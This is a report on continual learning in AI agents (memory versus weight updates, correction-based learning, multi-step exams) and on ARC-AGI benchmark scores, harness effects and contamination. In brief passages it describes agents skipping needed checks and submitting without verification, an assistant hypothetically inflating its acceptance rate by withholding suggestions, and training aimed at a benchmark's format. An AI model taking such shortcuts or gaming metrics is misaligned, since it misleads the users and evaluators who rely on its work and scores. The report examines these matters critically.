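Patel calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to do small jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated the results five out of ten. He was more troubled that the models didn't get better, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing what worked with the audience and what he liked. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one, who has to play Charlie Parker from them.

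This is one person's experience with the models of mid-2025. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel adds that AI companies are paying for training environments that teach models to use a browser or build a spreadsheet. He argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. Patel accepts that teaching a common skill like browser use once is cheaper than having every copy learn it, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A company could train a model to do that, but doing so for every such task in every laboratory would hardly be worth the cost.

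Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, also expects the next advance to come from systems that learn by acting. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, argue that imitating human data can make a system competent at much of what people do, but is unlikely to make it better than people in many fields. They want agents that learn over months or years in one continuous stream of experience, act on the world directly, and get their rewards from measurable results rather than a person's opinion of the answer. An agent that helps someone get fit, for example, might be rewarded for changes in heart rate and sleep. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). The 2025 paper gives reasons to expect such agents to do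 well, but doesn't prove that other kinds of system can't reach human level.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagrees. He said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". In an interview with Patel in February 2026, he granted that models need far more text than a person ever sees, but said that they start from nothing and, once trained, adapt well within a context of a million tokens. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he thinks the puzzle is interesting but probably doesn't matter. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, likewise expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

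Ryan Greenblatt, who replied to Patel's first essay, thinks reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing what went well and adjusting. Current systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each experience, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are improving. He also wrote that something other than failure to learn limited the systems on most useful tasks. In software, for example, they could not yet match a person given three hours. This second point is less true now that agents manage longer jobs, where failure to learn is more likely to limit them.

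A company's agents might also pool what they learn, even if each learns slowly. A reader of Patel's December essay suggested that an agent might need a thousand times more experience than a person to pick up a skill, but that tens of thousands of copies could gather that experience and the company could train the next version on it. The reader noted that this fails where nobody can run a thousand trials, as in winning a war. Patel, too, thinks that pooled experience would make learning systems very powerful, though the millionth copy in the same job would probably add little.

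Much of the disagreement is about whether a long context or a good set of notes can substitute for changing a model's weights. Both can clearly hold information, but it is less clear that they can hold a new skill or a new way of thinking. Giving an untrained chess network a record of a trained network's games would not make it play like the trained one. A large language model can make better use of such material because it already has many concepts and may only need to be told which ones apply. Those concepts help less the further a job is from anything in the model's training.

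There is no sign yet that continual learning has been solved. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, finds that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. Meinert and colleagues, most of whom work at the company FractalBrain, list ten desirable properties of a continual learner and know of no published evaluation in which one agent had them all. They call the list opinionated, and an agent could learn continually without having all ten.

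Whether this blocks AGI depends partly on the definition. A system that retained nothing between jobs would fail the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues but could still meet OpenAI's economic one. For paid work, the two-choice example is a fair guide. If many customers need the same skill and it changes slowly, regular updates may be enough. But the developer will probably never train on knowledge that belongs to one office, so the system has to learn it there. Patel is right that a lot of work depends on such local knowledge, but he hasn't shown that the system must learn it by changing its weights. Experiments that compare agents with and without their accumulated experience can test that more directly.

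### Test results that go out of date

A test result still applies to the same kind of task as long as the system's weights, harness and stored memory stay the same. If the system keeps learning, it may become better or worse, and repeating the test may only show that it remembers the questions. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that learn after release. Testers can copy the system, including its memory, and test the copy with learning switched off, but the result applies only to that copy.

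Medical devices that use machine learning are generally locked, meaning that they do not keep learning after approval, and any change to them needs validation. The reason, according to Newsbeast's report on *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), is that a change meant to improve accuracy can disrupt other properties of the device. *AEGIS* counts more than 1,500 machine-learning devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, had cleared or authorised by June 2026.

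Locking a model also carries a risk, because the model can't adapt when conditions change. A hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating different patients, and *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) warns that models that never receive updates can also endanger patients. The FDA now lets manufacturers specify in advance what they may change and how they will check those changes. Changes within an approved plan need no new application.

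AEGIS is a set of software checks that decide whether a retrained version of a model may replace the old one. To test it, Afdideh and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and ran every version on the same 4,067 patients. The first version caught 72.3% of sepsis cases. Adding data from another hospital raised the share from 75.3% in the preceding version to 80.9%, but false alarms among patients without sepsis rose from 7.1% to 11.9%. A later version caught only 70.2%, which was above the absolute minimum but far enough below the first version that AEGIS sent it to clinicians for review.

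The researchers set up these later rounds to trigger particular decisions, so the results show that the checks respond as intended, but not how often retraining goes wrong. In the last round, they deliberately corrupted the new data. The model then caught only 42.8% of sepsis cases, and AEGIS rejected it. But its score on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk was 0.912, only slightly below the first version's 0.922, so anyone relying on that score alone could have approved it.

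## Experiments on whether AI systems improve with experience

To test whether an agent learns from experience, researchers can give it the same task under two conditions, once with whatever it has kept from earlier tasks and once without. This is better than comparing its first task with its fortieth, because the fortieth may be easier. Researchers ran several such experiments in 2026 and found that agents improve with experience, but the improvement varies greatly from task to task, and experience sometimes makes them worse.

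### Comparing an agent with itself

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, from six kinds of work. Each consists of a series of related problems with a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working on them. The agent has to:

- answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database
- fix 19 bugs in two software projects
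- work out from 90 radio scans which channels are occupied
- estimate survival rates for a fictional disease from 20 sets of patient data
- play 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits
- forecast a furniture retailer's sales in 12 successive years

Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience ought to help. The main measure is normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves:

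gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, a gain of 25%. An agent that starts at 0.80 only has to reach 0.85 for the same gain. Without this adjustment, a strong agent could look like a poor learner just because it started near the maximum score.

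The best result was an average gain of 25.4%, give or take 3.6 points, by Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context. The rewards that Asawa and colleagues report for each task imply gains of about 71% in sales forecasting, 25% on the database, 24% on the radio scans, 23% in bug fixing, 7% on the disease and 3% in poker. The last two are too small to distinguish from zero, given how much the runs varied.

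The large gain in sales forecasting is partly due to the task's design. Each year the agent receives the previous year's sales from only one of three stores, so an agent with a memory has more data to work with. Remembering transmitters that have gone silent likewise helps in the radio task. Keeping records is useful but less demanding than working out how an opponent plays poker.

The benchmark has no human score to compare with, so a gain of 25% also doesn't mean that the agent learned a quarter of what a person would have. The maximum score requires answering every question without an exploratory query on the database, and solving every bug in one step in bug fixing. Even a perfect learner could not do that, since it would have to explore at the start.

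The experiment also compared ways of keeping experience. Some agents kept their whole history in the context, and others wrote their own notes. Mem0, a memory system, automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE, another memory system, updates a playbook after every problem. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code keep one long conversation and summarise it as it grows.

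| Way of keeping experience | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 20.1% | 25.4% | 6.2% |
| The agent's own notes | 7.8% | 18.2% | 9.4% |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | not tested | not tested |
| ACE | 8.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Codex or Claude Code | 14.6% | 23.9% | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. This slightly overstates its advantage in gain, because Mem0 did just as well with GPT-5.4, and notes may have done better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the elaborate systems were often poor value. ACE, for example, cost more than three times as much to run as the full history and achieved less than half the gain.

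The models in this experiment were released between December 2025 and April 2026, and newer models are now more advanced. The results are therefore better evidence about methods of retaining experience than about how much an agent can now learn at most.

### Outdated beliefs and bad lessons

The database task shows how experience helps and how it can mislead. The database contains Amazon product reviews for office products, electronics and musical instruments, with abbreviated column names and inconsistent conventions. For example, electronics prices are in cents, while the other prices are in dollars. For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that needs 12 queries to learn the layout and then answers correctly scores 0.2, while one that remembers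 the layout and needs only 3 scores 0.8.

After question 20, the database changes. A new column holds updated electronics prices, but the old column is still there, so a query that used to be correct still runs but returns an outdated price. The agent has to notice this and discard part of what it learned. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average reward on the whole task, 0.55, compared with 0.21 without memory.

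Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it, even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. They also overreacted to the latest result. In one sales run, an agent scored 0.945 and decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York. It then forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. That forecast scored almost the same, 0.936, but the agent drew the opposite conclusion and switched to forecasting growth of about 16% a year.

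Some agents perform worse with memory than without it. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won an average of 2.6 big blinds per hand without memory (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), but only about 1.0 when it had its own notes from earlier hands. Developers who add memory to an agent therefore need to test whether it helps with the intended task.

### Past attempts in context, changes to the weights, or both

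None of these agents changed its weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) from Apple and the University of California San Diego compared learning in the context with learning in the weights. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with about 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments: fixing bugs in one software project, managing files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing database queries.

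The agent attempted the tasks in each environment one after another, in five different orders. It tried each task 16 times in parallel, and its score was the share of those attempts that succeeded. It could learn from a task only after these attempts, so each score measured the benefit of earlier tasks rather than of practice on the same one. Some versions of the agent learned by putting records of past attempts in the context, while others used reinforcement learning to adjust a small set of added weights.

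The table gives success rates for the best method of filling the context, which kept one successful attempt per task until the context was full.

| Environment | No learning | Reinforcement learning only | Past attempts in context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| File management | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
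| Database queries | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the context. Reinforcement learning added only 2.2 points to the best version, which is small given the variation between task orders, and success in file management fell. The case for combining the two is stronger across all four ways of filling the context, because reinforcement learning raised the average under each. Under the weakest, it added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

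The result also depends on how the weights change. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried a second method, self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate the predictions it makes when it can also see a successful attempt or feedback. With self-distillation alone, the average success rate was 27.1%, lower than that of the agent that learned nothing.

With past attempts in its context, the agent spent less time looking up how the environment worked, because it could copy what had worked before. But it also skipped checks that the current task still needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without running a single query. The records of the attempts suggest that adding reinforcement learning brought back much of the checking, while the agent still saved time on familiar lookups.

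One of the file-management tasks was to split an electricity bill of $119 between four roommates. In one attempt, the agent with only past attempts in its context asked the other three for $31.25 each and submitted at once, which was wrong. With reinforcement learning added, it worked out the correct share of $29.75, read back all three requests and then submitted. Over 16 attempts, the first version succeeded 10 times and the second every time. (These attempts used a different way of filling the context from the one in the table.)

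A plausible explanation is that the agent sees a shortcut in past attempts, whereas reinforcement learning makes the agent less likely to take the shortcut when it leads to failure. Mirtaheri and colleagues do not claim that the extra checks caused the higher success rate. Testing that would require forcing some agents to check their work and preventing others from doing so.

Another reason for caution is that the model was small and answered without a reasoning step. Larger reasoning models may already have the habit of checking, in which case reinforcement learning would add less. They may also make better use of the same records in the context. But a larger model might learn more from each change to its weights. An experiment on one model can't show which effect is larger.

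Other comparisons have had different results. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite an experiment by Kion Fallah and colleagues in which changing the weights worked better than learning in context on a task of following adversarial instructions. They also discuss *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, by Anne Harrington and colleagues (2026), which compares prompts, supervised training and reinforcement learning under one set of rules. Its updates take place between stages and use curated data, so the study is closer to periodic retraining than to an agent that learns only from its own attempts.

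### Corrections after a failed task

Employees often learn when somebody tells them what they should have done. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this kind of learning in an AI agent at a simulated bank. The agent talks to a customer, played by another model, and has to take the right actions in the bank's database. It can search about 700 policy documents throughout. After each conversation, it writes a rule for future use and stores it in a memory outside the model, whose weights stay fixed. All three researchers work for the company that makes this memory system.

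The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times, going through all 97 before repeating any. One version was told only whether it had succeeded, while another was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, succeeded in 6.4% of conversations without memory, 10.3% with feedback on success alone and 17.0% with corrections as well. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

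Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent was not just storing the answers, because the stored rules describe types of situation and the simulated customer behaves differently each time. They also found that one model could use another's rules. Mistral Large did better with the rules that Sonnet 5 had written (28.9%) than with its own. This somewhat supports the idea that copies of an agent could pool what they learn, though the second model used the rules on the same 97 tasks.

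The reply rules out the simplest kind of copying, but the first-round results suggest that the agents learned little of general use. By the end of that round, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks. If those lessons had helped with new tasks, the agents with memory should already have been ahead. Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks in the first round with corrections, 5 with the verdict alone and 6 without memory, and these differences could easily be chance. With corrections, it solved 18, 16 and 23 in the later rounds. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can use a correction when much the same case comes up again. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the tasks are too independent for lessons to carry over. They may be right, but that leaves open how much would carry over in a real bank.

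Agents could also lose what they had learned. After Mistral Large solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task in the next round only 65% of the time. When it was told only whether it had succeeded, it solved fewer tasks but repeated its successes 88% of the time.

### Assignments that build on one another

In real jobs, later work more often builds on earlier findings than repeats the same case. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 series of five assignments, drawn from 89 professional roles and written by more than 50 specialists. In one series, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of a processor design. It first identifies which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and finally documents the faults for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach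 the next, and assignments it never reaches count as failures.

The tests covered newer models than *Continual Learning Bench* did, again with fixed weights. Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of the assignments with one submission each. When it could see feedback on a failure and try once more, it passed 47.7% and completed 28 of the 120 series. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% under the same conditions.

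These scores are a poor measure of learning. Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 86% of the series but all five in only 23%. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing any assignment it reached would get almost the same result, completing 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the series and passing 46% of all assignments. But the figures don't show that Opus 5 learned nothing. Later assignments have longer checklists and are meant to be harder, so experience may have helped it keep up.

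*Continual Learning Exam* proposes separating these possibilities by comparing each agent with a copy whose memory is reset before every series, but the published results don't include this comparison. Similarly, part of the improvement after feedback may come from having a second try rather than from the feedback.

The models' performance depended on the harness. Six models each ran in two harnesses. With feedback and a second try, they passed an average of 28.2% of the assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Differences in how the harnesses manage memory may explain some of this gap, but so may differences in how they handle tools and files.

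The marking also adds some uncertainty. An AI grader checks each submission against an average of about 27 requirements, and failing any one of them fails the assignment. In a sample, the grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its mistakes were independent, it would make at least one on more than half of all assignments with 27 requirements. The true share may be lower, because mistakes probably cluster on the harder requirements. The rate of agreement on whole assignments would be more useful.

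### Learning from live use

The agents in these experiments got feedback from graders that had the right answers or a detailed checklist. Tablan and colleagues point out that feedback in ordinary use may be late, wrong or missing, and they did not test how their agent would cope with that.

Developers can collect user feedback on a large scale and use it for retraining. For example, a coding assistant's developer could record which suggestions users accept, train on those records every night and release new weights each morning. The assistant would improve from one day to the next, and users might feel that it was learning on the job. During the day, however, its weights would be fixed and the same for every user.

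One way to test whether a system learns from use, or only changes when its developer retrains it, is to give two copies different work and compare them before the next release. If the system learns from use, each copy should have become better at its own work. If only retraining changes it, however often that happens, the copies will still behave alike.

The two can also be combined. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept the main model unchanged and trained a separate small set of weights for each environment. A company could in principle do the same for each customer, so that each assistant learned only from its own customer. Each assistant would then need its own safety tests, because the assistants would no longer be the same system.

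Acceptance is also an imperfect reward. Suppose that users accept 30 of an assistant's 100 suggestions. If the assistant stops making the 50 least promising ones, 10 of which users would have accepted, its acceptance rate rises from 30% to 40%, though users accept fewer suggestions in total. They may well prefer this, because bad suggestions are distracting, but the higher rate would not show that the assistant had become better at programming. To test that, the developer would have to give the old and new versions the same programming tasks and check the code.

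### Months of use and unrelated work

These experiments were short compared with the years a person may spend in a job. The series in *Continual Learning Bench* contain 12 to 120 problems. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, the longest of these tests, Claude Code with Opus 5 worked for about 59 hours in total when it had two tries at each assignment.

Longer use could change which method works best. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' software environment, when the harness kept both failed and successful attempts, the space for them filled up after about four of the 22 tasks. By the last task, the context held records of only three to six earlier ones, depending on whether the harness dropped old records or stopped adding new ones. An agent that worked there for a year would have to discard or summarise nearly everything, or move it into its weights. The long-term harms of changing the weights, including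 forgetting, would also have more time to appear. The main experiment measured success only in the environment where the agent was learning, so it could not show whether the agent was losing other abilities.

There is a little evidence on whether experience carries over to different work. Mirtaheri and colleagues took agents that had learned in one environment, through both memories placed in their context and added weights, and tested them in the others without further learning. Memories from each of the other three environments raised success at fixing software bugs but lowered it at file management. The added weights alone had mixed effects. The test used only one trained agent per environment for each way of filling the context, so the results could differ with other agents.

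## Benchmarks of unfamiliar problems and what their scores depend on

A system may do a task well because it learns quickly or because it has had an enormous amount of training. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself can beat a person who has played a thousand, although the person learned far more from each game. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because developers can raise a system's skill at a task by adding training data.

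This requires problems that are new to everyone who takes the test, and that give no advantage for what people or machines already know. Chollet published a set of such problems, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the paper. He later co-founded ARC Prize, which has released two more versions. Within six months in 2026, AI systems went from solving almost none of the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, to almost all of it, but people disagree about how much of the improvement came from better models.

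### Puzzles on coloured grids

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, so knowing a lot of facts doesn't help. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

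Making language models larger did little to improve their scores on these puzzles. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of them by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models became good at them only when they began to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 did from late 2024.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% in December 2025, according to company figures collected in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025). Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026.

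A high score on these puzzles is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it may seem. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that the puzzles have a very specific structure, since each has one correct answer and the solver must find the simplest rule that fits. A program can search for such rules without being good at much else. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe one such program with no neural network, though it solves only 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

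### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a bucket and another pours paint, and that the goal is to reproduce a picture in the corner. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

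ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, usually for no more than 20 minutes, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, so the statement doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them.

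The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for its competition. An AI's score on each level it completes depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. If an even number of people completed it, h is the larger of the middle two numbers. Only actions in the game count, so the AI can think for any length of time between moves without penalty. A level it doesn't complete scores zero.

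The score for a game is a weighted average. In a game with five levels, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A level can score somewhat more than 100% if the AI needs fewer actions than h, but a cap keeps the score for the whole game from exceeding the weighted share of levels completed. (The paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, while its printed formula allows about 132%.)

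The squaring makes scores hard to interpret, since a score of 10% may mean that an AI rarely solves the games or that it takes many more actions than people to solve them. An AI that completes every level with twice as many actions as people scores only 25%. One that matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40% (6/15), even though it finishes less of the game.

A score of 100% is also well above the average person's score, because people who gave up on a level don't affect h. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

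### From under 1% to nearly 100%

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. At launch, the scoring rule compared AI with the second-best of ten human players. ARC Prize soon switched to the median player, which raised Opus 4.6's score to 0.50% and made it the best of the models tested at launch.

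Models at this stage could often tell what a key did but not how to use it to solve the game. In the paint game, Claude Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one key rotated the bucket and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the bucket first. ARC Prize also found that models mistook new games for old ones. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one case, in which GPT-5.5 confused a game about key combinations with the arcade game Breakout.

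Scores then rose quickly. The table also includes results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In the Standard harness, every model gets the same simple interface and chooses which notes to carry from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for keeping track of a long conversation.

| Date of result | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
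|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not reported |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The harness in the Standard column gives every model the same interface, so its scores show that newer models became much better at these games. The difference between the columns is about as large as many of the differences between models. The choice of harness can also change the ranking, since Gemini 4 Argon scores below GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in one harness and far above it in the other.

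### Separating the model from the harness

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Each row of this table compares the same model at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
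| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Changing the harness adds between 36 and 80 points, depending on the row. Changing the reasoning effort affects the score a lot in the Standard harness but by only about three points in the other. The 99.9% that OpenAI publicised is the best of six similar results, and the model did slightly worse with maximum effort, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

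The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. In the top row, the model is set to no reasoning and should have little hidden reasoning to keep, yet its score still rises by 61 points with the harness. Summarising the history therefore probably accounts for much of the gain, at least at that setting.

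But a good harness was not enough for earlier models to score highly. OpenAI reported in July that keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. With similar features, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% on private games that are meant to be harder. Most of the difference between 38.3% and nearly 100% must come from the model.

More elaborate harnesses can close much of the gap without a new model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. They report 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize has not verified this score, which covers only the public games. When a game scored below 80, the researchers also reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result.

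Such gains may not carry over to other games. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The high score shows that the model could read the grid and use the controls well enough to win. Its failure on the other suggests that the harness had supplied a strategy the model couldn't find for itself.

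### Which score should count?

OpenAI argues that the official test handicapped its models. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some short notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex, so it argues that a test without these features measures performance under conditions that few users encounter.

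ARC Prize chose a simple setup because it makes comparisons between companies easier and because a future AGI should not need special help to deal with a new task. The model can also write down any information for later use, so choosing poor notes is a real weakness.

Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's case. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objected to harnesses designed for the benchmark, but considered general settings fair if they were available to every customer and had not been developed for this test. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

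The Provider Adapter result is the fairer comparison with people, because the human players didn't forget their reasoning after every move. The Standard result is more useful for comparing models with each other, though even a uniform harness can disadvantage a model trained to work differently.

Comparing one model's score in one harness with another model's score in the other is a mistake. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, when the comparable figure was 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this error and says that TNW's own coverage had made it too.

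### Fewer actions than people, but not AGI

GPT-6 Astra, run with the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so Astra was more efficient than a typical successful player. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it learned to win.

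Astra also kept precise notes, in a shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the order of planned moves. This is good evidence that it had worked out how the games functioned, since ARC Prize accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries.

Counting actions leaves out the cost of running the model. Astra needed less experience within each game than people did, but the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. The score also leaves out whatever Astra learned in training.

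ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, even though the model met the organisation's criterion for beating the benchmark, at least in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, whereas these games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Real work often has none of these features. ARC Prize had already said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

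The same caution applies to low scores. ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A score below 1% in March therefore showed that AI had a real weakness, but not how common such weaknesses were. Tasks chosen because machines do them badly will make machines look worse than a representative sample would.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of just applying known ones.

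### Contamination and training aimed at the test

A score can be misleading if the model's training data contained the test problems or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination. Benchmark developers try to prevent it by keeping problems private. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, raised the share of private tests from 20% to 45% over three updates in 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*.

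A model can learn a benchmark's format in training even when the test problems are kept secret. ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 as grids of numbers, without naming the benchmark or saying which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. This strongly suggests that its training data included a lot of ARC material, though not necessarily the private puzzles.

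A developer can exploit a benchmark's known format without having any of the test problems. The developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of such puzzles, a private test problem may closely resemble one the model has practised. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that this has probably happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. A high score on them may then reflect skill gained through extensive practice, which Chollet wanted to exclude.

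For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones. It also checked whether games were too similar by seeing if one program could solve two of them. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games probably had too much in common.

This makes training for the test harder, but developers can still train models on exploration and puzzle games in general. Claude Opus 5 was the first model whose score led to a public argument about such training. ARC Prize attributed its 30.2% score to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. Anthropic has not explained the improvement.

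Results on another private set of puzzle games, Witness, give some support to the second explanation. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common elements, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. Better reasoning could also have contributed.

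Systems built specifically for the benchmark can score highly on it. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 competition with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the Standard harness. The two systems were tested on different sets of games, so the scores don't establish which is better at them. Still, few people would consider the competition entry as generally intelligent as Astra, which can also write software and answer legal questions.

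### Faulty problems and changing figures

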